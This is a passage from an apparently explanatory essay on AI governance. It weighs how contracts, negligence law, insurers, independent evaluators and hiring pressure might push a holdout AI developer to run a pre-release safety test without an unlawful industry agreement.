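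Contracts with customers can create a larger penalty. Suppose a developer promises each of its 1,000 largest customers that every model has passed the test, and agrees to refund each of them $1 million if the promise is false. Skipping the test could then cost it $1 billion, twenty times the fine its competitors had in mind. But customers may prefer the new model to the refund and waive their rights. Non-customers harmed by the model would have no claim under the contract, and the fifth developer could decline to offer such terms.

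Injured people can instead sue for negligence. If four of the five leading companies run a test, a victim can argue that reasonable care required the fifth to run it too. The table-saw makers allegedly feared this argument. Courts treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from such suits, but thinks liability cannot ensure safety by itself. One reason is that a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns.

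Buyers and insurers can pressure the fifth developer much sooner. A bank may refuse to buy untested models, and its insurer may charge more if it uses them. An extra premium of $300,000 a year could easily exceed what the bank saves by choosing a cheaper model. The Supreme Court has recognized since 1919 that a business may generally choose on its own whom to deal with. But insurers would have to make these decisions separately. In 1993 the Court allowed states to pursue claims that insurers and reinsurers had used a boycott to force changes in standard liability policies. Insurers also have little data from which to price a rare disaster, and most people who pay $20 a month for a chatbot will never ask an insurer about it.

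These substitutes all work better if outsiders can find out who ran the test and what the result was. An independent evaluator can publish that information without restraining anyone, as the ophthalmologists' academy did with its opinion. Karpf doubts that the evaluators will be independent enough, and quotes the writer SE Gyges's objection that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A fixed-term contract with a guaranteed right to publish would address the objection about revocation but not the one about staffing.

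The fifth developer can keep evaluators away from its unreleased models. Evaluators can still buy a subscription on the day of release and start testing then, much as NSS Labs tested security software without the vendors' help. But if the test takes 60 days, up to 10 million people will have used the model for two months before anyone publishes a result.

Employees may have more influence than customers. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that some candidates mention a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its competitors about how much recruits care. Each engineer is free to choose an employer on this basis. But if the four developers agreed not to hire from the fifth until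 it adopted the test, that would be a no-poach agreement, and the Justice Department has prosecuted such agreements as crimes.

The fifth developer will compare this pressure with what it gains by releasing early. If 2% of the other four's subscribers switch to it, it gains 800,000 customers and $192 million a year in revenue. It has little commercial reason to run the test unless buyers, insurers and lawsuits threaten to cost it more than it earns from those customers. Without that threat, the other four have a growing reason to shorten their own tests.
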